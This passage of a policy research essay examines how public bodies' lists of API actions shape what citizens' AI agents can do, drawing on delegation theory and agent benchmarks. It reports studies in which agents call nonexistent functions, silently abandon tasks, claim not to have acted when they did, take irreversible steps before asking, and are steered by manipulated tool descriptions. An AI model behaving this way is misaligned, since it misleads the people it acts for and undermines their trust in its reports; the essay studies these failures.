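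This omission matters more because the documents disagree about confirmation. According to the glossary, the citizen reviews everything before any submission, but the architecture guide lets the system skip confirmation when a form is already complete, to reduce friction. A person could therefore end up with a claim that she did not confirm and that her agent cannot withdraw.

The permission scopes have a similar gap. They set out what one person may do for another, such as a parent for a child or a carer for a disabled adult. There are nine:

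- view the status of a case
- view personal data
- submit forms and applications
- receive alerts
- manage consent to share data
- make payments
- appeal decisions
- correspond with departments
- full authority, which includes all the others

Appeals have their own scope, but amending and withdrawing do not. A department would have to fit them under another scope, and its choice could change who may do them. For example, the glossary suggests that an advice worker should be able to view a client's case and correspond about it, but not submit forms. The worker could not start a claim, but could withdraw one if the department treated withdrawing as correspondence rather than as submitting a form.

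Adding a "withdraw" scope and a "withdrawn" state would take little work, because the prototype's format already has room for both. Its log of every action, with a receipt for the citizen, would help prove when a withdrawal took place. But under this model, a department that did not want to offer withdrawal could leave it out and still publish a complete set of documents.

### Rationing the actions on offer

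A public body can also limit who may use an action it offers, how often and at what price. The Australian Taxation Office's cap of nine electronic revisions per activity statement is a mild example. Such limits may become more common if agents make requests easier to send. Schmitz and colleagues call the resulting surge "agentic flooding" when it strains the service.

The 84 cases came from a search in which a language model suggested 2,288 services in 12 countries that might be affected. To be included, a case needed a source that blamed AI, a plausible way in which AI could make requests easier, and evidence that demand had changed. Fewer than one in twenty met these criteria. Officials made the link to AI in 58 cases, and only third parties made it in the other 26.

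None of this proves that AI caused the surges. Demand for a public service also depends on policy changes and the economy, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT came out. Only 25 cases have figures for demand over time. The researchers also included only services with an apparent surge, so they had no comparison group. Officials may have blamed AI wrongly in some cases and overlooked it in others.

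Governments responded to the surge in 56% of cases, often with something modest such as guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues count three main kinds of response:

| Response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for the public body | 21 | Better detection of fake medical certificates in Brazilian disability claims |
| More friction for applicants | 14 | A block on some internet addresses during a Japanese consultation |
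| Changes to the service | 13 | A way to check that a case number is genuine in South Korea's online courts |

The researchers did not measure how well these responses worked. One of the responses is an Australian government plan to bring back fees for freedom of information requests. The government cited a wave of AI-generated requests and put the plan into a bill in September 2025, which opposition and crossbench politicians attacked. One passage of the paper lists reintroduced fees among the responses that seem effective, while others describe them as only under consideration. Nobody has yet paid the fees, so the Australian case is not evidence that fees reduce demand.

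Other limits apply to intermediaries. In the Netherlands, companies lodge objections to property valuations for homeowners. A reform stopped these companies from collecting fees on certain types of request. Homeowners could still object, but the companies had less incentive to do it for them.

Britain has used a stricter rule for driving tests, which are in short supply and which resellers have bought up. In November 2025 the Department for Transport announced that only learners, not their instructors, would be able to book and manage their tests, and that learners could change each booking only twice. It planned to introduce the rules from spring 2026.

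The first of these rules restricts who may act, and the second adds a precondition to the "change" action. The department aimed them at resellers, but they would also affect a learner's AI agent. An agent that moved the test whenever an earlier slot appeared could use up both changes in an afternoon, leaving the learner unable to move it again if she fell ill. Whether software may act for the learner at all is a separate legal question about mandates.

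### Fraud, capacity and equal treatment

Public bodies have serious reasons for such controls. In its introduction to an interview with Boston's chief information officer, the Burnes Center warns that agents could reserve scarce services, submit fraudulent requests or overload public systems. It presents the city's MCP server as a middle path between blocking agents and letting them improvise.

Fraud is the best reason for strong identity checks. The Brazilian certificates show that people already use AI to support false claims, and someone with a stolen identity could use an agent to withdraw another person's claim. But neither risk requires a public body to remove an action for everyone, including people who have proved who they are.

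Limited capacity justifies some limits on lodging claims. Caseloads at some German social courts rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some letters in these cases ran to more than 4,000 pages. A page limit might have shortened them, but a cap on the number of requests would not have.

The capacity argument is much weaker for amending and withdrawing claims. If agents can't do either, officials have to assess unwanted claims and deal with appeals over mistakes that claimants could have corrected. A public body that is short of staff should want agents to be able to do both.

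Equal treatment is the hardest of the three to judge. The most capable agents cost money, so a person who can afford one might get an appointment before someone who rings the office. But Schmitz and colleagues point out that fees and in-person appointments deter poorer and less digitally literate people most. Charging for a welfare application is also illegal in many places. A limit on each applicant, enforced through digital identity, would treat people more evenly than a fee, provided those without a digital identity have another way to apply.

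### When a rate limit becomes policy

The Apolitical essay objects that traffic limits can become entitlement policy made by infrastructure teams. Suppose a benefit office accepts 500 claims a day through its API and 600 arrive. After ten working days, 1,000 claims are waiting, and a new claimant's agent has to wait two days to lodge a claim. If benefit starts on the day the office receives the claim, the claimant loses two days of money. A minister would have to change the regulations to start every claim two days late, but an engineer can cause the same delay by setting the API limit.

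If the office sets a quota of requests for each software company, everyone who uses that company's agent shares it, so people who use a popular agent wait longer than people who use an obscure one. A quota for each claimant avoids this, but the office has to identify each claimant first.

Technical staff need the power to act quickly. A crashed system accepts no claims, and nobody can hold a consultation while a system is failing. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to add friction during a surge for a similar reason. Adding friction is fast and needs little new infrastructure, while redesigning a service can take years and cutting a benefit is a decision for legislators.

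The objection is therefore strongest against limits that outlast the emergency. A public body could make each limit expire after a few days unless the official responsible for the benefit renews it and publishes the reason. It could also date a claim from the agent's first attempt to lodge it, so that waiting in the queue doesn't reduce the payment. Engineers could then protect the system without accidentally deciding how much people receive.

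Even then, a body that may benefit from lower demand would decide whether to renew. Schmitz and colleagues note that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many eligible people have claimed in the past. If agents helped more eligible people to claim, the department would need more money, which gives it a financial reason to keep the list short.

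## What changes when the counterparty writes the options

A benefit office can save money by keeping the list of actions open to a claimant's agent short, even if the agent is completely loyal to her. Research on AI alignment mostly studies whether an agent pursues what its principal wants. A loyal agent does this by comparing every action on the list and picking the best one for the claimant. But that makes it easy to predict, so the office can work out what the agent would pick from each possible list, then publish the list that leads to the cheapest result.

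A better agent makes a better choice from the listed actions, but the list stays the same. Someone who tested the agent by comparing its choice with the other listed actions would find nothing wrong, because the list never included the action that would have served the claimant best.

Any of this can happen without the office intending it. If a team runs out of money before it builds the "withdraw" option, the agent has the same list of actions as if the team had left it out on purpose.

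### How a list can favour its author

The simplest way a public body can distort the options is to leave out an action that the law allows. Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, offers an example that does not involve AI. Most people claim it through a website designed by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). *You reap what you code* (2023), a study by the charity Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), describes regulations that let certain groups claim up to a month before they become eligible. Official guidance names some prisoners and young people who are about to leave care at 18. The department had not programmed the online system to accept early claims, so care leavers had to wait until their birthday to apply. An AI agent using that system could submit a claim just after midnight on the birthday, but it could not use the right to claim early.

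A body can also make some actions much harder than others. Lodging might take one API call, while withdrawing takes a signed letter. According to an older CPAG report, *Computer says 'No!'*, claimants had to manage Universal Credit online but appeal to a tribunal on paper. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, found in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) that the department put some claimants through a "problem-solving" stage before they could ask it to reconsider a decision. The law did not provide for that stage, and the department told JUSTICE that such problems should not be happening.

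Bundling combines actions that a claimant may want to take separately. When someone submitted a valid Universal Credit claim, the system automatically sent a notice to stop the older benefits that Universal Credit was replacing. It did so even if the claimant later withdrew the claim, and they generally could not go back to the old benefits. "Lodge" therefore included a second action, "end my other benefits", which "withdraw" did not reverse. CPAG describes a couple who lost their child tax credits this way and then learned that their savings of more than £16,000 disqualified them from Universal Credit.

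A default applies to anyone who does not ask for something else. The Universal Credit form had no question about when the claim should start, so the award began on the day of submission. Some people, including those whose disability had delayed them, could have the claim backdated by up to a month, but they had to know this and ask by telephone or in a message.

Finally, the description of an action can steer people even when every word is true. After a claimant created an account, the website warned her to finish the claim within 28 days, but not that she would lose benefit for each day she took. In the year to February 2023, two in ten claimants lost at least a day's entitlement because of the time they took to finish, and 4% lost 15 days or more. Nobody knows how many would have finished sooner with a better warning. A mistaken description can do similar harm. In the Upper Tribunal case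 *Martin Paterson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a helpline wrongly told a man who phoned to claim Universal Credit to wait three months, and he claimed seven weeks after the call.

CPAG campaigns on these issues and collects many of its cases from advisers, who see people when something has gone wrong. The cases therefore do not show how common each problem is, and they do not prove intent. A CPAG representative told Computer Weekly (*Charity demands transparency in digital universal credit system*) that the department seemed to have "designed a system that works well for them" and needed to think more about claimants.

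A capable agent can overcome some of these distortions. It does not tire of long forms, and it can check a description against the regulations, although only experiments can show how often AI models do so. It can change a default if there is a field for it. But it cannot call an action that does not exist or separate two actions that the system always performs together. As agents improve, a public body that wants to hold down demand would get less from tedious forms and more from leaving actions out or bundling them together.

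### What a missing action costs

An example with invented figures shows how far the two sides' interests can diverge. Of every 100 claims, 20 need amending and 10 should be withdrawn. A citizen loses £100 if she cannot make a necessary amendment and £300 if she cannot withdraw when she should. The public body spends £40 on each amendment and £10 on each withdrawal.

If the body offers only "lodge", citizens lose £5,000 in all (20 × £100 plus 10 × £300), an average of £50 per claim. If it offers all three actions, citizens lose nothing and the body spends £900 (20 × £40 plus 10 × £10), or £9 per claim.

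| Actions offered | Citizens' loss per claim | Body's cost per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lodge | £50 | £0 | £50 |
| Lodge and amend | £30 | £8 | £38 |
| Lodge and withdraw | £20 | £1 | £21 |
| Lodge, amend and withdraw | £0 | £9 | £9 |

A body that counts only its own costs offers "lodge" alone, which is the worst list for everyone taken together. Giving even a little weight to citizens' losses would change its choice. It would offer "withdraw" if it valued each pound a citizen loses at more than about 3p, and "amend" if it valued that pound at more than 40p.

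The example leaves out what the body spends when people cannot correct their claims. Suppose each appeal costs the body £400. If more than one in ten of the uncorrected claims ended in an appeal, offering "amend" would save it money. But if a separate tribunal service pays for the hearings, that saving may not appear in the body's budget.

AI agents could change this calculation by making amendments almost effortless to submit. Suppose they submit many more amendments, but citizens gain no more in total than they did from the original 20. The benefit of "amend" stays at £2,000 while each amendment still costs £40, so costs exceed the benefit above 50 amendments, or 2.5 times the original number. At 60 amendments, three times the original number, the body spends £2,400 to save citizens £2,000.

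Even then, removing "amend" is a poor remedy. If agents amend each of the 20 claims three times and only the first correction helps, a limit of one amendment per claim brings the cost back to £800. "Withdraw" is safer, since nobody can withdraw the same claim twice. Handling the withdrawal of all 100 claims would cost the body £1,000, well below the £3,000 that the ten useful withdrawals save. A limit would be necessary only if agents kept lodging and withdrawing new claims.

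### The economic theory of delegation

Economists have studied this arrangement since 1977, when Bengt Holmström analysed how one party should limit the choices of another that knows more but wants something different. In *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), the party in charge, called the principal, commits to a set of decisions, and the better-informed party, called the agent, picks the one it prefers. Here the public body sets the options, and the citizen picks from them through her AI agent.

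Take home help, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for ten hours a week. The "state", written θ, is the amount the body would consider right if it knew all the facts about a citizen. Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The citizen knows θ and the body does not, but she always wants a little more, by an amount b. If she gets y, the losses are:

- **Body:** (y − θ)²
- **Citizen:** (y − θ − b)²

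Squaring means that an error of two hours is four times as bad as an error of one.

Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit Holmström with proving that the best list in this setting has no gaps. The body allows everything up to some cap, c. A citizen takes her favourite amount, θ + b, unless it exceeds the cap, so the cap affects only people with θ above c − b. For that group, the body does best by setting c equal to the average amount it considers right, which is halfway between c − b and 1:

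c = (c − b + 1) / 2, which gives c = 1 − b

This holds as long as b is below one half. At one half, the list shrinks to a single action.

If the citizen wants one hour more than the body does, b is 0.1 and the cap is 0.9, or nine hours. Citizens with θ below 0.8 get exactly what they want, and the body takes a loss of 0.1² = 0.01 on each of them. For the others, the body's loss comes from integrating (0.9 − θ)² between 0.8 and 1, and the citizens' loss comes from integrating (0.8 − θ)² over the same range.

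| List | Body's average loss | Citizen's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, no cap | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Everything up to 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.0027 |
| Only 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0933 |

Even a selfish body may want to offer a long list of options, which is some reason for optimism. As the last row shows, a body that offered everyone five hours would do almost ten times worse by its own standard than one that let citizens choose up to nine, because it would make no use of what they know about their needs.

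The cap is less encouraging because, for any b below one half, the body gains 4b³/3 while the citizen loses 8b³/3, twice as much. It also harms the people with the greatest needs. Someone who needs three hours gets four, while someone who needs ten gets nine, although the body would have given her ten if it had known her need.

Alonso and Matouschek extended the theory to other preferences and distributions, and found that gap-free lists are best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates one of their tests. The test multiplies the probability that the state is θ or lower by the difference between the chooser's ideal at θ and the list-writer's average ideal over those lower states. For home help this gives θ × (θ + b − θ/2), or θ²/2 + bθ. If the result plotted against θ bends upwards, as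 it does here, the best list contains no decision, one decision or an unbroken range.

The model fits a list of procedures much less well than it fits hours of home help. "Lodge", "amend" and "withdraw" have no order from less to more, so "everything up to 0.9" has no obvious meaning for them. The simple cap fails even with two numerical decisions. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) gives an example in which a strongly biased chooser should face a limit on the sum of the two decisions. With a smaller bias, the best list can allow two combinations and forbid a compromise between them.

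It is also unrealistic to assume that the bias b is constant. A claimant may agree with the office entirely when withdrawing after finding work, but not when disputing a refusal. *Random Cap* (2026) treats squared losses mainly as a mathematical convenience and constant bias as the more restrictive assumption. If the bias varies, a single upper limit may no longer be enough.

The body also has to know how likely each state is, which is hard for a new service. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) drops this requirement and finds that the best list can consist of a fixed default, a gap, and a range of choices with randomly drawn limits. A benefit office would struggle to justify such a list, because chance could determine which claimants may amend their claims.

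*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) covers another variant, in which the chooser can refuse every option the proposer offers. Under some conditions, the proposer does best to offer the full range. A homeowner considering an insulation grant can refuse, but someone with no other income can't realistically refuse to claim a benefit.

Besides guarding against a chooser's bias, leaving out an option can encourage her to gather information. Ball and Gao study a chooser who starts out uninformed and must make an effort to learn about her situation. If the bias is small, the best list omits the option she would pick in ignorance and those close to it, which gives her a reason to find out more. The Universal Credit form created a similar incentive by not letting claimants leave a question blank. But this helps only people who can get the answer quickly. CPAG describes people who waited for a bank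 account so that they could fill in the field, and lost benefit for each day they waited. One Ukrainian refugee waited nine days after arriving in Britain.

The biggest mismatch is that, in the theory, the best list of options is the one that best serves the party that writes it. For a public service, that standard predicts what a self-interested body would do but is a poor guide to what the law should require.

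### Cases that nobody foresaw

Even a body with the best intentions would write an incomplete list. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares instructions for AI systems with contracts. A complete contract would specify what to do in every possible situation, and people can almost never write one. They fail to imagine some situations, decide others are not worth the drafting, and leave out conditions a court could not check.

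Action lists have the same gaps. Suppose a couple lodges a joint claim and separates the next day, and only one partner wants to withdraw. "Withdraw" would end the claim for both, and "amend" may not allow a joint claim to become a single one. A designer could add an action for separating couples, but it would not cover cases where one partner dies or goes to prison before the office decides.

Some gaps in contracts are strategic. A party that knows about a missing case may keep quiet because mentioning it would weaken its position. A benefit office knows its own rules far better than most claimants do, so it is more likely to be the party that keeps quiet.

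Human contracts work despite these gaps because people fill them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A person with the same job would walk around the vase, even if her contract did not mention it, because she knows she could lose money or her reputation by breaking it. Lawyers call such unwritten duties implied terms. A clerk who hears about the separated couple can likewise look for a sensible solution, but an agent that calls an action missing from the list only gets an error.

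An escape action such as "refer to a person" restores some of that judgement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe contracts that deliberately leave a question open for a third party to settle later, when more is known. In a public service, the action should accept a request in ordinary words and return a time-stamped receipt. It should also pause any deadline, because otherwise a claimant could lose her right to withdraw while her request waits in a queue.

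But the official who answers works for the counterparty, while people who rely on implied terms expect a neutral process to settle those terms. A claimant would still need a way to challenge a refusal.

Referrals also cost money. In the example of 100 claims, suppose the body offers only "lodge" and "refer to a person", and each referral costs £60. The 30 people who need to amend or withdraw would cost it £1,800, or £18 per claim. That is much better than a £50 loss to citizens but twice the cost of offering the proper actions. The body could at least learn from the record of referrals which actions to add. If 20 of the 30 requests were corrections, it should build "amend".

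### A public body's duty to follow the law

One objection is that a shop may hide its "cancel" button to keep a customer's money, but a public body such as a benefit office has to apply the law, and courts can correct it when it does not. This objection has some merit, and the missing question about start dates on the Universal Credit form is a good test of it.

CPAG's *No requirement to request backdating before a claim to universal credit determined* describes the case of AM, a young man with autism who claimed universal credit in March 2020. The department decided his claim in April without considering an earlier start date. When he asked for one in July, it refused, arguing that he should have asked before the decision, although the form had given him no place to do so. Three judges of the Upper Tribunal ruled against the department in September 2022, and the Court of Appeal did so in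 March 2024. Claimants can now ask for an earlier date after the decision.

The law protected AM's right, but it took more than three and a half years from his request. CPAG represented him, so its account comes from the winning side. But the Court of Appeal itself criticised the form, calling the lack of any chance to ask for backdating "very unsatisfactory". The judges hoped that someone would draw their concern to the minister's attention. After the judgment, CPAG was still urging the department to change the form.

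In another case, the design of the form limited the use of a legal right. The regulations give people who submit an incomplete claim at least a month to correct it while keeping the original date. Because claimants cannot submit the online form with blanks, the department described a defective Universal Credit claim as "almost impossible". A claimant argued that starting the form and logging off should count as an incomplete claim, but in 2020 the Upper Tribunal held that no claim exists until the person presses "submit claim".

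The duty is weaker still where the law gives the body a choice. When lawyers challenged the department for not accepting early claims, it replied that the regulations allowed it to accept them but did not oblige it to. Claimants also cannot sue the department for negligence over bad advice, because a 2010 judgment held that it owes them no duty of care. Their remaining options are appeals and judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully.

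"Serving the citizen" is ambiguous too, because a public body also answers to taxpayers and other claimants. It can sincerely believe that spending less on amendments serves the public. Schmitz and colleagues cite research on governments that go further and tolerate, or even deliberately maintain, burdens that discourage people from claiming.

Legal duties work best when they name the action. A court can enforce "the office must accept a withdrawal through its API" more easily than a general duty to be fair, and can do so without waiting for a claimant to lose money.

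### Short lists as a safety measure

A better argument for short lists is that the agent may not be loyal after all. It might misunderstand the claimant, follow malicious instructions hidden in an email, or pursue some goal of its own. An agent cannot misuse an action it cannot call, however clever it is, and this protection does not depend on anyone understanding how the model works. Delegation theory also supports the argument, since Ball and Gao note that a more biased chooser should get less discretion.

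The same 100 claims show roughly when the argument holds. Offering "withdraw" saves citizens £3,000 and costs the body £100, a net gain of £2,900. If each mistaken withdrawal costs a claimant £300, plus £10 to handle, the action is still worth offering with nine mistakes but not with ten. If a mistake costs her £1,000, perhaps because she misses her rent, three mistakes outweigh the gain, and a 3% error rate is plausible for an untested agent.

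But the body can reduce the harm without removing the action. It could ask the claimant to confirm each withdrawal herself, or let her reverse one within a week. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) propose a test for online platforms that restrict users' agents. A restriction passes if it addresses a concrete risk, no milder measure would achieve the same aim, and its drawbacks don't outweigh its benefits. They accept fraud, server load and safety as grounds, but not speculation about what might go wrong. They had mainly commercial platforms in mind, and one of them works for an AI company, but the test suits a benefit office well. A ban on "withdraw" would pass the first part and usually fail the second, because a confirmation step would be enough.

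A body that feared disloyal agents would first remove the actions that do the most damage and are hardest to undo. For people on the older British benefits, that was "lodge", which permanently ended their existing payments. A list that includes "lodge" but not "withdraw" keeps the more dangerous action and removes a way to limit the damage. It looks more like an attempt to save money or development time than a safety measure. It also doesn't restrict an agent that uses the website instead of the API.

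Delegation theory also suggests that the claimant, rather than the office, should shorten the list, because the party that delegates sets the limits and she is the one delegating to her AI agent. If she doesn't trust it to withdraw claims, she can permit it only to lodge and amend them. She would not consider harm to other people, such as fraud against taxpayers or the loss of a former partner's share of a joint claim, so the office still needs some limits of its own. Where mistakes would hurt only her, the office could offer the full list and let her decide which options her agent may use.

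## How AI agents behave when options are missing or slanted

A missing "withdraw" action does less harm if the claimant's agent notices the gap and tells her. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether agents notice missing options and how wording, defaults and page design change what they pick. They used simulated shops, airlines and trading accounts as well as commercial websites, but did not test agents inside a real public service. *RADAR* sent agents to real government portals but stopped at the login. Every prediction below about the benefit claim is therefore inferred from other settings.

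The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The experiments don't cover models released in late 2026.

### When the needed action is missing

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one version, the agent can do what the user asks. In the other, going ahead would be wrong, and the agent passes only if it refuses or asks for clarification. One of the eight kinds of task removes a tool the agent needs, and the table shows some of the results for that kind.

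| Model | Right on both versions | Held back without the tool, among tasks it could do with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 100% |

Each kind of task has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model tried every task once, so small differences mean little. Still, missing tools were the easiest of the eight problems, with models getting 67% of those pairs right on average, compared with 28% when they had to notice conflicting evidence. Newer models are not always better, since GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5.

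If these results apply to benefit claims, a claimant using Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would very probably learn that the benefit office offers no "withdraw" action. With GPT-5.1 or Gemini 3 Flash, she would have about an even chance of learning this.

Models did worse when a tool disappeared partway through a conversation. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 200 conversations in which the user asks for something that needs a missing function, which the benchmark supplies on the next turn. Gemini 3 Pro refused at some point in 66.5% of the conversations, GPT-5.4 in 65.5% and GPT-5 in 40%. The researchers' software looked for phrases that signal a refusal, so it may have missed some refusals with unusual wording.

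The lowest scores came from small models trained specifically to call tools. One, xLAM-2-8b, refused in 10% of the conversations. It still passed 73.5% of them under the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the state of the system and can overlook a wrong step if the agent recovers. An audit of 78 conversations in which xLAM models failed to refuse found that 92.3% contained a call to the missing function. In one, the model placed a stock order with a function it did not have, then placed the order again when the function came back, which left the user with two orders.

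An MCP server would reject a call to an unlisted "withdraw" tool, so an invented call would probably do the claimant no direct harm. She would be worse off if her agent didn't tell her about the error. When a user asked Qwen3-8B, another small model, to fill a car's tank and start the engine, the refuelling function was missing, so the model started the engine and did not mention the fuel. Similarly, an agent asked to update the claimant's address and withdraw her claim might update the address and leave the claim running without telling her.

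### When the only action is the wrong one

The list in the opening case contains "submit", so it is not empty. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested what difference an irrelevant tool makes. They built requests around 296 tools, then withheld the tool each request needed. In one version, the model had no tools. In the other, it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A model failed if it invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

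With thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B failed 5.1% of the time when it had no tools and 46.6% of the time when it had an irrelevant one. The smaller Qwen3-8B failed 4.1% and 36.2% of the time, respectively. A weak agent that sees only "submit" might therefore be more likely to make a mistake, such as filing a second claim, than one that sees an empty list. But these are small open models from 2025, and the leading models in *AgentAbstain* usually refrained from acting even when other tools were available.

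When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to think before using tools, its failure rate with no tools available rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. The same training without the thinking step raised it only to 41.4%. Training on mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also increased failures. Written instructions reduced failures only marginally. A further round of training reduced them more, but made the model less useful at its ordinary tasks.

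### Workarounds and irreversible steps

Researchers disagree about whether an agent should look for a workaround when the option it needs is missing. The scoring instructions in *UniACE* (2026) give full marks to an agent that finds a valid workaround, or that does what it can and explains what it could not do, and no marks to one that fails silently. Liu and colleagues accept only a refusal or a request for clarification.

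When a claimant wants to withdraw a benefit claim but the system has no option for it, a good workaround is for the agent to draft a withdrawal letter, because she can read the letter before she sends it. The agent should ask her before it reports her new wages through "amend" to try to get the claim refused, because that is a different legal choice from withdrawing.

Asking first also matters when the available actions are hard to undo. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. Suppose a benefit office offers "lodge" and "withdraw" but not "amend", and a claimant asks her agent to correct her rent. An agent that acts the same way could withdraw the claim before finding out that a new one will start three weeks later.

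Many models do ask before they change anything. Zhao and colleagues tested this in simulated airline and retail services whose written policy requires the user's consent before each change to the database. GPT-5.4 obtained consent every time, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for at least 97% of its changes. Qwen3-14B did so for only 29% of its changes in the airline service and 34% in the retail service. But asking would help the claimant only if the question mentioned the lost date, which "Shall I withdraw the claim?" does not.

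### A duty to report the gap

Across all eight kinds of task in *AgentAbstain*, models handled the version that called for restraint correctly in 59.9% of the runs that the researchers classified. The failures fell into three groups:

- In 19.7% of runs, the agent went ahead as though nothing were wrong.
- In 17.8%, it took no critical action but did not tell the user that it had held back.
- In 2.6%, or 115 runs, it acted and then told the user that it had not.

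An agent that holds back without telling the user can cause harm. For example, a benefit claimant can withdraw a claim only before the office decides on it. If her agent stops without telling her, she may assume that the job is done and miss the deadline. Kimi K2.5 silently held back in 37.6% of its runs.

This is a good reason to require agents to report missing options to their users. A useful report would name the action the agent looked for, list what the office offered instead and give any other legal route, such as a letter or telephone call. The duty should fall on the agent's developer, because the public body cannot see what the agent tells its user. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) recommends that policymakers work with AI safety institutes and independent evaluators to check whether agents follow rules about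 their interfaces. An evaluator could test the reporting requirement by removing a tool and checking whether the agent tells the user.

A claimant needs a receipt from the public body as well as the agent's report, because some agents say they held back when they actually acted. GPT-5.1 did this in about one run in ten on tasks that change something.

The public body could make a missing option easier to notice by adding a "none of these" action. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have trouble refusing because their training rewards function calls. The new action may help because a model could then report that nothing fits by calling a function, but the experiments on missing tools did not compare lists with and without such an action.

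Zhao and colleagues tested a cruder remedy, software that spotted suspicious calls and told the model to try again without using a tool on that turn. GPT-5.4's refusal rate when functions were missing rose from 65.5% to 89%. But in 11 of 12 comparisons across six models, fewer conversations ended correctly. One reason was that the software often intervened on the wrong turn. For the five open models, at most 49% of the interventions in any comparison came on the turn when the model should have held back.

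A benefit office knows which actions its own system lacks, so it could list "withdraw" with the note "not available here; write or telephone before the decision". Reading that note is easier for an agent than working out that the option is missing.

### Descriptions and the order of the list

Even when the list includes the right action, how that action is described can affect whether an agent picks it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of the same tool and changed the description of one. They ran each of 258 requests with the tools in both orders.

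The most effective single edit added a claim that the tool was the best for its purpose and an instruction to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. The effect on Qwen2.5-7B was just as strong. With a combination of edits, the edited tool was used more than 11 times as often as the original. Claiming that a tool was "actively maintained" also increased its use, as did naming well-known companies in the case of GPT-4.1.

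The order of the tools mattered even when their descriptions were identical. GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second tool correctly.

The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their choice had no consequences because both tools did the same thing. "Amend" and "withdraw" do different things, so a clear instruction to withdraw should outweigh considerable promotion of "amend". Promotion is more likely to sway the agent if the claimant says only "I've found a job, please sort out my claim". An office that puts "amend" first and describes it as "the best way to report any change" could probably steer many agents away from "withdraw" without criticising it.

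Neutral descriptions of the actions are an easy remedy, and they can include warnings. "A new claim will have a new date" may discourage a claimant from withdrawing, but she needs to know it. "Most people are better off amending" is advice from an office with an interest in what she chooses. Someone outside the office could test the wording by giving several models the same requests with the actions in different orders. If the choices change with the order, the descriptions are not guiding them well enough.

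### Defaults, suggestions and first offers

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, compared eight models with people in a game where the player chooses a basket of prizes and can pay to see what is inside. In some rounds, the game offers one basket as the default.

People chose that basket about 51% of the time when it was not the default and 88% when it was. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it essentially every time it was the default, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed close to the human rate. When the game suggested a random basket at the start, people took the suggestion 37% of the time and the models took it between 62% and 99% of the time.

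Following the default often raised the agent's score, because the default was a basket with many prizes. GPT-4o mini's average rose from 143 points to 180, close to the maximum of 184. An agent that follows defaults does well when the person who sets them wants it to do well.

Another experiment, with 2026 models, also found that agents are easy to steer. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery shop adapted from an earlier study of human shoppers. They used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. Each agent chose between two products in six categories.

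| What the shop did | Chose the favoured product, reasoning off | Chose the favoured product, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 50% | About 50% |
| Selected the product in advance | 92% | 86% |
| Said it had the highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning weakened the effect of the default but slightly strengthened the effect of the appeal to other customers. Individual results also differed widely from the averages. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default only 48% of the time, no more than chance.

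The agents had no instructions about which products to prefer, so keeping the default had no obvious downside for the user. Choosing the product with happier customers is not clearly a mistake either. A claimant who says "withdraw my claim" has stated her preference, so a preselected "keep my claim open" should influence her agent less. Defaults would probably matter more for details she does not mention. For example, her agent might well accept the default start date on the Universal Credit form.

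Halimeh and colleagues propose that websites label defaults and popularity claims in machine-readable form so that agents can discount them. They also suggest that an agent recheck important actions against the user's stated criteria before carrying them out. They did not test either idea.

AI agents can also strongly favor the first offer they receive. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, AI assistants dealt with AI agents for restaurants and building contractors. The assistants accepted the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and market, and almost never took the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. A benefit office could exploit this by answering a request to withdraw a claim with an offer to pause it. An agent with the same tendency might accept the pause without checking whether it could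 insist on withdrawal.

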